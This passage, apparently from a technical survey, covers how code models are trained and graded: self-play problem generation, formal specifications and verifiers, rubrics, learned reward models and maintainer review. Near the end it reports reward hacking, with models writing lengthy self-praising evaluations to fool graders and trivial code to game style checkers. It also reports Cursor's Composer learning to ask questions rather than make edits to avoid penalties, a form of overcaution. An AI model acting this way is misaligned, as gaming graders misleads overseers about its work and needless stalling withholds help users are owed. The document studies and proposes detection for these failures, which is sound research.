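For the training experiment, the developers took 880 human-written problems and had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, make harder versions of those it always solved. This added 586 problems. They then trained the same model on different combinations and reported the best score during each type of training:

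| Training problems | LiveCodeBench v6, hard (%) | LiveCodeBench-Pro, easy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 64.6 |
| 880 human-written | 45.1 | 70.8 |
| 586 generated | 47.6 | 71.8 |
| Both | 48.7 | 72.9 |

The generated problems did slightly better than the human-written ones, and combining them did best. The differences are small, since 3.6 points on the 80 hard problems is about three problems. Choosing the best score during training also makes all the results look somewhat better than they would in practice.

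In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) started from 101 resolved issues, with their projects, tests and developers' fixes. Their proposer breaks the repaired code again, and the solver tries to fix it. They first measured how often the solver both succeeded and failed at the same task, which gives it a useful comparison. Of 63 groups of four attempts at a task, 47 contained only failures and three only successes, so 79.4% gave the solver nothing to learn from.

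They therefore added a stronger model with fixed parameters as a teacher. If the solver fails every attempt at a task and the teacher succeeds in at least half, the solver imitates the teacher's repairs. The solver then trains by reinforcement learning on tasks that it sometimes solves, but less often than the teacher. The proposer earns a reward when its task is useful for either stage.

After this training, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B solved 31.7% of SWE-Bench Pro, up from 27.7%. Liang and colleagues also trained the same model with their own version of Self-play SWE-RL, and it reached only 29.1%, so the earlier gain of 7.8 points doesn't automatically carry over to another model and a smaller training run. Adding a teacher to that version without the new selection rules gave 29.9%, while plain imitation of a teacher on more than 6,500 tasks gave 30.8%. These scores varied by about one point between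 evaluations, so the ranking is less certain than the overall improvement.

Starting with more human material helped a little. With longer training, the score reached 32.0% when starting from 101 issues, 32.6% from 400 and 33.3% from 1,000. But on a separate benchmark of terminal tasks, the model that started from 1,000 issues did worse than the other two. Self-play can produce a lot of training from a small collection of issues, but the skills it teaches still depend on what is in the collection.

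### Why the solver gets tests instead of a written request

Wei and colleagues chose not to have the proposer in Self-play SWE-RL describe each bug in words, as a user would, because the quality of free text is hard to judge automatically. A program can confirm that a bug makes a test fail, but not that a description would tell another programmer what to fix. Good written issues are also scarce compared with the number of bugs a model can make.

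Wei and colleagues doubt that self-play could teach a model to communicate with people. Two copies of a model can develop a private shorthand, just as DORA's copies settled on conventions that other Diplomacy players didn't share. The researchers therefore advise against using self-play to improve a model's natural language unless the training still includes current human language.

Each written statement BenchEvolver produces describes a program that already exists. A working programmer usually starts with an incomplete request and writes a program that doesn't exist yet. A model can practise implementing thousands of complete descriptions, but when a user asks it to remove the duplicates from a list, it still has to find out or guess which copy to keep.

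## Replacing tests with formal specifications and proofs

Formal verification can prove that a program behaves correctly on every permitted input, which a finite set of tests usually can't do. It needs a specification written in logic instead of a list of examples. Proofs remove a major weakness of tests as a training reward, but somebody still has to decide what the specification should require.

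### What a verifier does

A formal specification of a function consists of a precondition, which describes the inputs the function must handle, and a postcondition, which describes the acceptable outputs for each input. For a function that returns the largest number in a list, the precondition is that the list isn't empty. The postcondition is that the result is in the list and is at least as large as every number in it.

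A verifier is a program that tries to prove that code meets its specification. Dafny is a programming language with a verifier built in, and Verus is a verifier for Rust programs. Both turn the code and the specification into logical formulas and pass them to an automatic solver. If the solver proves all the formulas, the program meets its specification on every permitted input.

Loops make this harder because the solver can't determine in advance how many times a loop will run. The programmer therefore supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after each pass. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives an invariant for the largest-number function, which is that the current maximum is one of the numbers read so far and is at least as large as all of them. The verifier checks that this is true at the start and that each pass preserves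 it. When the loop ends, the function has read the whole list, so the invariant implies the postcondition. A model that writes verified code has to supply these proof hints as well as the program.

### Soundness and completeness

For a given specification, let Y be the set of programs that satisfy it and Z the set of programs that the verifier accepts. Wilf and colleagues define two properties:

- Soundness, Z ⊆ Y: every program the verifier accepts satisfies the specification.
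- Completeness, Y ⊆ Z: the verifier accepts every program that satisfies the specification.

Test suites are generally unsound, because a wrong program can pass every test. Verus is sound, apart from possible bugs in the verifier and the software it relies on. Its false accept rate is therefore zero, as long as "correct" means "satisfies the specification". In the earlier example of a hard task, the test suite passed 10% of wrong programs, and 53% of the rewarded programs were wrong. With a sound verifier, no rewarded program would violate the specification, however hard the task.

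No general verifier for an ordinary programming language can be both sound and complete, so Verus and Dafny reject some correct programs. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) gives an example in C. The task is to count the cells in a diamond of order n. Order 1 is a single cell, and each further order adds all the neighbouring cells. The program correctly returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. GPT-5.5 wrote a specification that followed the problem's step-by-step definition, but the solvers couldn't prove that it matches the formula, because the proof requires induction. Given only the code, the model wrote a specification that repeated the program's formula, and the proof succeeded at once.

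### Writing "remove the duplicates" in logic

The obvious first postcondition for the duplicates task is that no number appears twice in the output:

out[i] ≠ out[j] whenever i < j

A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this specification, so a verifier will accept it. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mistake for sorting, where an empty list satisfies "the output is in increasing order".

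A second postcondition excludes the empty list by requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input:

x is in the output if and only if x is in the input

The specification needs careful wording. A specification for sorting would require each number to appear as many times in the output as in the input. Here, that requirement would contradict the first postcondition whenever the input contains a duplicate, so no program could satisfy both.

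| Postconditions | Outputs accepted for [3, 1, 3] |
|---|---|
| No number appears twice | [], [1], [7, 2], [3, 1], [1, 3] and infinitely many others |
| The same, and the output has the same numbers as the input | [3, 1] and [1, 3] |
| Both, in order of first appearance | [3, 1] |
| Both, in order of last appearance | [1, 3] |
| Both, in ascending order | [1, 3] |

The first two postconditions leave the order open, so they accept 120 outputs for a list of five different numbers. Logic can express any of the three orders exactly, but only the person who wants the program can say which one is right, or that any order will do. In that case, the specification can stop at the second row, and a program that returns [1, 3] won't fail because somebody copied [3, 1] from another solution as the expected output.

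The second postcondition also contains a decision. It rules out the reading that drops every number occurring more than once, since a program written that way returns [1].

Software can help find such open questions. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system in which a model translates a requirement into logic several times and a solver checks whether the versions are equivalent. Persistent disagreement suggests that the requirement has more than one plausible reading. For the duplicates task, the solver could show that two versions differ on the input [3, 1, 3], and the user could then choose between them. The method would miss the question if the model chose the same reading every time.

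### Propose, Solve, Verify

Formal specifications can also serve as tasks in self-play. Absolute Zero checked answers by running programs on particular inputs, whereas Wilf and colleagues had a model write whole specifications and used Verus to check the programs written for them. Their loop has five steps:

1. The solver makes ten attempts at every specification in the pool, and Verus checks each attempt.
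2. The system trains a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the verified solutions, with at most one solution per specification.
3. It labels each specification by the share of attempts that passed: easy (at least 80%), medium (20% to 80%), hard (above zero but under 20%) or impossible (zero).
4. The proposer sees three labelled examples from each class and writes a new specification at a requested difficulty.
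5. The system discards repeats and specifications that aren't well formed, adds the rest to the pool and starts again.

They chose imitation over GRPO because the verifier, Verus, is incomplete, meaning it can't prove some correct programs. GRPO gives failed attempts a negative advantage, so it would make the model less likely to write those programs. Imitating only verified programs avoids this. The problem may be less serious than it sounds, because the model must also write the proof hints, and an attempt that Verus can't prove has usually failed at that part.

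The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, with 3 billion parameters. In the transfer setting, training started from 274 specifications translated from Dafny, and the model was new to the two test sets, verified versions of MBPP (78 problems) and HumanEval (85 functions). In the other setting, the loop started from the test set's own specifications, without any human-written solutions. The table gives pass@1 in percent:

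| Method | MBPP, transfer | HumanEval, transfer | MBPP, training on its own specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaVerus, an earlier method that only prompts a model | 6.5 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| Imitation without new problems | 11.0 | 11.0 | 3.8 |
| Propose, Solve, Verify | 25.3 | 16.2 | 36.8 |

The paper's headline improvement of "up to 9.6x" comes from the last column, where 36.8 is 9.6 times 3.8. The comparison is weak because imitation without new problems did worse there than prompting alone. The transfer result of 25.3% against 11.0% is a better guide to what the new problems add.

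The verifier was essential. When the system trained on all generated solutions, verified or not, the MBPP transfer score fell to 11.3%. The difficulty labels mattered much less, since the score was still 23.0% without them. The solver passed 55% of attempts at problems meant to be easy and 36% at those meant to be hard, so the proposer had only partial control over difficulty. Increasing the number of new problems per round from 4,000 to 32,000 raised the MBPP score from 21.8% to 32.0%, but the HumanEval score stayed at about 14%.

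The 274 starting specifications come from problems that people wrote, so the method extends a human collection. The new specifications don't have to describe a program that anybody wants. If one requires only that no number appear twice in a list, the solver can satisfy it by returning an empty list. No user is waiting for the program, so this lets nobody down, but the solver learns very little from such a task, and the check for well-formed specifications wouldn't remove it.

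Both benchmarks also give the model a finished formal specification, so the scores measure how well it writes programs to match one. A user who writes "remove the duplicates from a list" hasn't supplied a formal specification.

### SpecRL: learning to describe existing code

Models can also learn to write the specifications. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model finished Dafny programs and trained it to add the specification and proof hints. The verifier's verdict alone is a poor reward for this task, because the postcondition "true" always passes but places no constraint on what the program does.

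Their solution is to reward specifications for rejecting outputs the program can't produce. Before training, the system runs each program on some inputs, and a language model changes the outputs to plausible wrong ones. In their main example, the program returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. The table compares three specifications that this program satisfies:

| Input | Real output | Changed output | A: for non-empty lists, at least as large as every number | B: A, and the result is in the list | C: B, and −1 for an empty list |
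|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| [] | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts | rejects |

A specification earns 0.05 if the system can extract it from the model's answer, another 0.15 if the code compiles and another 0.30 if the proof succeeds. It also earns 0.50 times the share of changed outputs it rejects. Specification A therefore gets 0.625, B gets 0.875 and C gets 1. Answers that alter the program or give a trivial specification such as "true" get nothing.

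Huang and colleagues trained with GRPO, despite the concern about incomplete verifiers. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 232 contest programs that weren't used in training. Within eight attempts, it produced a verified specification for 16.8% of them, up from 11.2% before training. In single attempts, the average share of changed outputs that its specifications rejected rose from 18.2% to 24.3%. Both parts of the reward were necessary. When the researchers removed the reward for a successful proof from a smaller model's training, its specifications rejected more of the changed outputs, but fewer of the specifications could be proved than before training.

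Huang and colleagues call a specification complete if it allows only what the program can do, so they judge specifications against the existing code. Suppose a user wants to keep the first copy of each number, but the program also sorts the result. For [3, 1, 3], the program returns [1, 3], and one plausible changed output is [3, 1]. The reward is then higher for a specification that rejects [3, 1], which is the answer the user wanted.

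The same happens when the program is acceptable but the user doesn't care about order. The best specification would accept both outputs, but the reward favours one that accepts only [1, 3]. SWE-bench's tests have a similar fault when they enforce details of one developer's fix. An exact description of an existing function is still useful, for example when proving something about another function that calls it, because verifiers use the called function's specification, not its code.

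### Translating requirements into logic

Somebody has to translate a user's request from ordinary language into logic before a program can be proved to meet it. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models do this on 581 contest problems. One simplified example asks for the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list. A specification that only requires the number to be at the returned position is too weak. For 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], it accepts position 3, counting from zero, although the leftmost is 1.

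Agarwal and colleagues made the models' specifications executable and ran them on hidden examples, which included inputs that competitors had devised to break each other's programs. A specification had to accept every valid input and correct output, and reject every invalid input and wrong output. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%, while three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. Stronger models have since replaced these.

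Writing the specification was often harder than writing the program. A program only has to produce the right output, whereas a specification also has to exclude all the wrong ones. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could solve, in Python, 153 of the 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification.

Other results are much better. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports that its system's specifications matched the intended meaning in 97.4% of cases on VERINA, a collection of 189 problems with human-checked formal specifications. Three problems had descriptions vague enough to allow several defensible specifications. The results are probably better than those on the contest problems because the tasks were easier and the answers were judged differently.

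Reference specifications can be wrong. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit with Claude flagged possible faults in 80 of the 161 reference specifications in a benchmark for the proof language Lean. In 21 of them, the apparent fault was a misreading of the problem. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports an inspection of a sample of programs that models had verified. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations.

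A wrong program can mislead a model that writes its specification. In a study of C programs, Wang and colleagues had models write specifications from a written requirement and a program that might not meet it. Of 903 wrong programs, only about a quarter received a specification that appeared to express the requirement. Some wrong programs passed verification, more often because the specification copied the program's mistake than because it was too weak.

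With GPT-5.5's specifications, only 33 of the 903 wrong programs passed (3.7%), but only 126 of the 500 correct ones did (25.2%). Suppose a training system used this procedure as its check, and 10% of a model's attempts were correct. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 33 wrong programs and 25 correct ones would pass, so 57% of the rewarded programs would be wrong. That is slightly worse than the test suite in the earlier example, even though every accepted program would have a valid proof. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, so current models might do considerably better.

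### Checking the translation

Since the verifier can't judge the translation, researchers have tried other checks, including going back to tests. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) reports that two models together supplied working specifications and proof hints for 98.2% of 110 Dafny programs. Tests with known answers exposed weak postconditions even where the proof had succeeded. The expected answers in such tests have to come from somewhere other than the specification, which brings back the problem of supplying them.

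Another option is to ask a language model whether the specification matches the requirement. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that their examples had shown to be wrong.

Amster and colleagues suggest that a judge that sees the requirement first is biased towards finding it in the specification. In their tool, one model therefore translates the specification back into English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compares the translation with the requirement. In one case, the requirement was to remove the first element of an array, but the translation described an array without its last element, which exposed a wrong index in the specification.

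The tool was tested on 362 Dafny specifications, 182 of which didn't match their requirements even though they had passed Dafny's verifier. It caught 94.5% of the mismatched specifications and wrongly disputed about 8% of the faithful ones. Its average accuracy over the two groups was 93.1%, compared with 84.0% for asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 directly. With a stronger model as the judge, a variant of the tool was no better than a direct question that included a list of common mismatches, so the two-step method may matter less as models improve.

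These specifications are short, and their requirements are unambiguous. For "remove the duplicates from a list", the back-translation might be "each number from the input appears once, in any order". A judge could reasonably accept this, although the user may have wanted a particular order.

### How much software has a proof

According to Bursuc and colleagues, formal verification covers only a tiny fraction of software because it has required much more human labour than programming. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) gives figures for two of the best-known projects. The operating system kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof, or 19 lines of proof per line of code. CompCert, a verified C compiler, has about 6,000 lines of compiler code and 32,000 lines of proof. One study of large verification projects suggests that proof length grows with the square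 of the statement's length.

Companies also use these methods where mistakes are expensive. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) describes how the defence and electronics company Thales proved security properties of more than 7,000 lines of C in 2021. Amazon has used formal methods since at least 2011, partly to check the designs of its cloud services.

Language models are making proofs easier to produce. Bursuc and colleagues report that the best single model's success rate at supplying the missing proof hints for 782 Dafny programs rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025. Given complete specifications, the models they tested could together write verified programs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

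Even when proofs take less effort to produce, someone still has to decide what to prove. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, compares a specification to a contract and warns that "you might have said something you didn't mean". The proof may also rest on assumptions that don't hold where people use the software. It does rule out mistakes in the implementation, which leaves fewer possible causes to check when something goes wrong.

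The average project in SWE-bench has about fifty times as many lines of code as seL4. Verifying one changed function would be more realistic than verifying the whole project, but somebody would still have to write the function's specification. They would naturally start from the issue and the tests, which disagree in many of the audited tasks.

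## Grading requirements that no test states

A project's maintainers may reject a function that removes duplicates even if it passes every test and has a formal proof. It may repeat a helper function the project already has, ignore the project's naming style or lack documentation. It may also behave oddly in a case nobody considered. For example, Python treats the number 1 and the truth value True as equal, so a typical implementation turns [1, True] into [1]. Whether this is a bug depends on what the list is for.

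People rarely write such requirements down, because their colleagues already know them or because the case has never come up. Security is often one of them. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) reviews 628 studies and runs new tests on current models. The paper reports that leading agents write working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a benchmark based on real projects.

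Some requirements prevent problems that would appear only after a later change to the code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from a C++ project that asks for a function called `LOG_WARNING` to handle every warning the program prints. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 passed the first line to the new function and printed the others directly. For now, this prints the same text as passing the whole warning to `LOG_WARNING`, so a test of the output can't detect the difference. But if somebody later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text, the first line of each of these warnings will go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer therefore made passing the whole warning through the function a condition of acceptance.

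### Would maintainers merge the code?

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared how often AI-written code passed tests with how often it was ready to merge. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Each had taken the original developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent couldn't see the developers' tests, and passed them in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff reviewed 15 attempts by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

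Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and three had formatting or similar faults. One didn't implement the main function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took. Four attempts are too few to give reliable rates. The reviewers also didn't maintain these projects, which have unusually strict standards.

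For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and they weren't told which patches people had written.

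The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches they would merge on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores averaged 24.2 points below the test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

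Unstated requirements explain only part of this gap. The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, and better tests could have caught many of these. They rejected others that worked but had poor style or didn't follow the project's standards. GPT-5 had much more trouble with code quality than Anthropic's models.

The agents also had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, but METR helped the agents by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the leading score on SWE-bench Verified has since reached 97%, according to Kadam. It is unclear whether maintainers' approval has risen as quickly. In METR's data, approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. Among models that were the best available when released, the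 difference was smaller and far from statistically significant.

### The Remote Labor Index

People can also judge whole projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 freelance projects in fields including animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. Each consists of a written brief, any files needed for the work, and a professional's finished result. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compare an AI agent's result with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

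Mazeika and colleagues first gave the evaluators a list of criteria for each project. They found that work could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design, so they asked for an overall judgement instead.

In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for that model, 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Models can evidently improve quickly at work that no test suite grades, although the scores don't show which training rewards produced the improvement.

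Scores on the index can't be compared directly with scores on a coding benchmark. The index excludes back-end development, which is hard to assess on the evaluators' web platform, and projects that require talking to the client. Many of the failures in 2025 had little to do with programming, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. An agent also has to match one professional's work rather than pass fixed tests.

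The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time in 2025, but agreement was easy because nearly every project failed. Two people who each approved a random 3% of the projects would agree 94% of the time. Agreement will be a more useful measure now that some agents succeed on two projects in five. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex.

### Rubrics

Human review is too slow for training runs with millions of attempts. A common substitute is a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model applies to each attempt.

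The FrontierCode benchmark shows how much work a careful rubric can take. Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent, hired more than 20 open-source maintainers to write 150 tasks for it, and they spent over 40 hours on each task. Programs check what they can, such as whether the patch changes files it should leave alone, and a model judges matters such as readability. Failing any criterion marked as a blocker reduces the score to zero. The rubric's author tests it by trying to get a deliberately bad solution accepted, then submits a good solution with a different design to see whether the rubric wrongly rejects it. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score at first, with 51.8% on all the tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest.

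In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a human-written rubric to produce training examples. The rubric gives equal weight to following a sensible workflow, gathering useful information, planning ahead and avoiding errors. At each step, the agent proposes up to five actions. A grading model, which can also see the human fix, scores each action from 0 to 4 on each criterion, and the system carries out the action with the highest total. Only attempts whose final code passes the tests enter the training set, and the model then learns to imitate them.

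Their 36-billion-parameter model solved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified before training. Training on attempts selected by tests alone raised this to 36.6%, and adding the rubric raised it to 42.6%. The agent also needed fewer steps, 32.0 on average instead of 35.2. These results show that the rubric encouraged better working habits, but not that maintainers would find the code more acceptable, which the benchmark's tests can't measure. The researchers chose which habits to reward, a process they describe as largely manual.

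A model can write a rubric for each task instead. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore a project and write criteria with weights from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then decided whether a patch met each criterion, without running any code. The score is

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and sᵢ is 1 if the patch meets it and 0 otherwise. For the duplicates task, a rubric might look like this:

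| Criterion | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the first copy of each item | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses the project's existing function for comparing items | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Changes only one file | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | | 4/6 = 0.67 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

Patch B scores higher because it fits the existing code better. But if the user wanted the last copy, both patches get a high score for the wrong behaviour.

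Raghavendra and colleagues used their rubrics to choose the best of 16 patches, not to train a model. On SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, choosing by rubric solved 54.2% of the problems, compared with 50.2% for the best alternative, in which a model rated each patch. Choosing at random would have solved 39.6%, and choosing perfectly would have solved 65.6%.

The researchers also had GPT-5 classify the rubric-based objections to patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. It judged 54% of the objections useful, often because the patch missed the cause of the problem or an unusual case. The other 46% were of little use, for example because they required one particular fix. Rubrics can therefore reject good code for the same reason overly specific tests do. Because a model made the classifications, they are weaker evidence than a maintainer's opinion would be.

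*SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes rubrics for scoring an agent's intermediate steps during training. A model writes criteria for each issue, including which files the agent should need and how many steps it should take. A correct fix in an unexpected file could therefore lose reward.

### Learned reward models

A learned reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, scores an answer without an explicit list of criteria. Its scores r usually predict those choices through the formula

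P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. The scores also reproduce preferences that have little to do with quality. Kadam cites research on feedback-trained language models in which much of the gain in reward came from longer answers, though that research didn't examine code.

A developer can also skip the comparisons and ask a general language model for a verdict. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) tested how well such verdicts reveal damaged code. The study used two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, both trained with GRPO, one rewarded according to test results and the other according to a stronger model's verdicts. In the original evaluation, under 1% of their answers were invalid Python. When Fetanat generated new answers to the same 421 problems, 63% were invalid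 for the version trained on tests and 67% for the version trained on verdicts.

Most of the invalid answers had a misplaced closing bracket, so the code couldn't run. The grader, a 72-billion-parameter model from 2024, approved 61% of the invalid answers from the version trained on verdicts. With 128 attempts per problem, the grader approved at least one answer for 96.4% of the problems, but running the code confirmed a correct answer for only 28.3%.

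The version trained on tests was damaged in the same way, so this doesn't show that training on a model's verdicts damages code. The cause may lie in how the files were saved or loaded. The 28.3% is also too low, because many of the tests call a function by a name that the problem statement doesn't give. When Fetanat supplied the names to the original, untrained model, its pass@128 on the MBPP problems rose from 12.5% to 79.4%. Still, the grader gave almost no sign that most of the answers had stopped working, even though a syntax check would have revealed this at once.

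### Asking the user

An agent that doesn't know which copy of a repeated item to keep could ask the person who does. This works if the agent asks about the right things and doesn't ask too often.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its agent Composer partly on how people respond to it in real use. The company turns these interactions into rewards and can release an updated model every five hours. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's results, the agent's edits lasted 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These figures are for the training as a whole, so they don't show how much the questions helped.

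Composer also learned to ask a question whenever an edit looked risky, because it could lose reward for a bad edit but not for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants its agent to ask about ambiguous requests, but nothing limited this incentive, and the agent made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user accepts it and −1 if not, and a question earns 0. If the agent has a 40% chance of guessing what the user wants, an edit earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so the agent asks a question instead. Asking is sensible if the answer leads to a good edit, but a pointless question also earns 0. Subtracting a small penalty for each question and rewarding the final result would help, although the penalty would have to reflect how much users mind being interrupted.

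During training on prepared tasks, another model can play the user, but its answers will be consistent only if the task's author has already decided which copy to keep.

### Can stronger graders make this reliable?

In its 2025 report, METR left open whether language models could grade subjective work well enough to replace tests. If they can, METR argued, the gap between passing tests and producing mergeable code is less likely to be a lasting barrier.

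There are good reasons to expect progress. Judging a patch is often easier than writing one, especially when the grader is given the human fix. In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues used a grader that solved only 43% of SWE-bench Verified to train a model that already solved 48.0%. The trained model reached 50.6%, compared with 46.8% after training on attempts selected by tests alone. These differences are small for 500 tasks, but they suggest that a grader needn't be better at programming than the model it trains. Raghavendra and colleagues found that more capable models wrote more useful rubrics.

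The opposing argument is that training searches for the grader's mistakes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents a grader's score for an answer y as

J(y) = r(y) + B(y) + ε

where r(y) is the answer's true quality, B(y) is the grader's bias and ε is random noise. As with faulty tests, the bias matters more than the noise. Suppose two programs have true qualities of 0.7 and 0.6, and the worse one includes long comments praising its own design, for which the grader adds 0.2. It then scores 0.8 against 0.7, and the update makes this kind of program more likely. A bias that raised both scores equally would do no harm under GRPO, which subtracts the group's average.

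Models do find such biases. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models wrote lengthy evaluations of their own answers to fool the grader. *RubricArmor* (2026) connects this with an older finding that training against a learned reward model beyond a certain point lowered quality, as measured by a better reward model. In programming, Kadam similarly describes models that were trained on a single automatic measure of code quality and learned to write trivial programs, in which a style checker flags very little.

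Developers can check during training whether the model is exploiting its grader. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model's answers every 20 steps with both the training grader and a stronger model from another family. If the first score rises while the second falls, the model is probably exploiting the training grader. The method also leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each step, so the model can't keep optimising for exactly the same list. *RubricArmor* tries to repair faulty criteria before training begins. Neither approach removes a bias that both graders share.

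A stronger grader makes fewer mistakes on ordinary code, but that doesn't settle the dispute, because training changes the code it has to judge. The evidence so far favours using a model's judgement alongside tests, not instead of them. Huang and colleagues kept only attempts that passed the tests, however well the agent had worked. Kadam found that methods that revise code using a style checker preserved correctness mainly when they also required the code to pass tests or a similar check.

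Tests can't distinguish between two working patches that differ only in style, and people don't always agree on which is better. Maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. A grader that copied one maintainer perfectly would still reject code that another would accept, so someone has to choose whose standards to train on.
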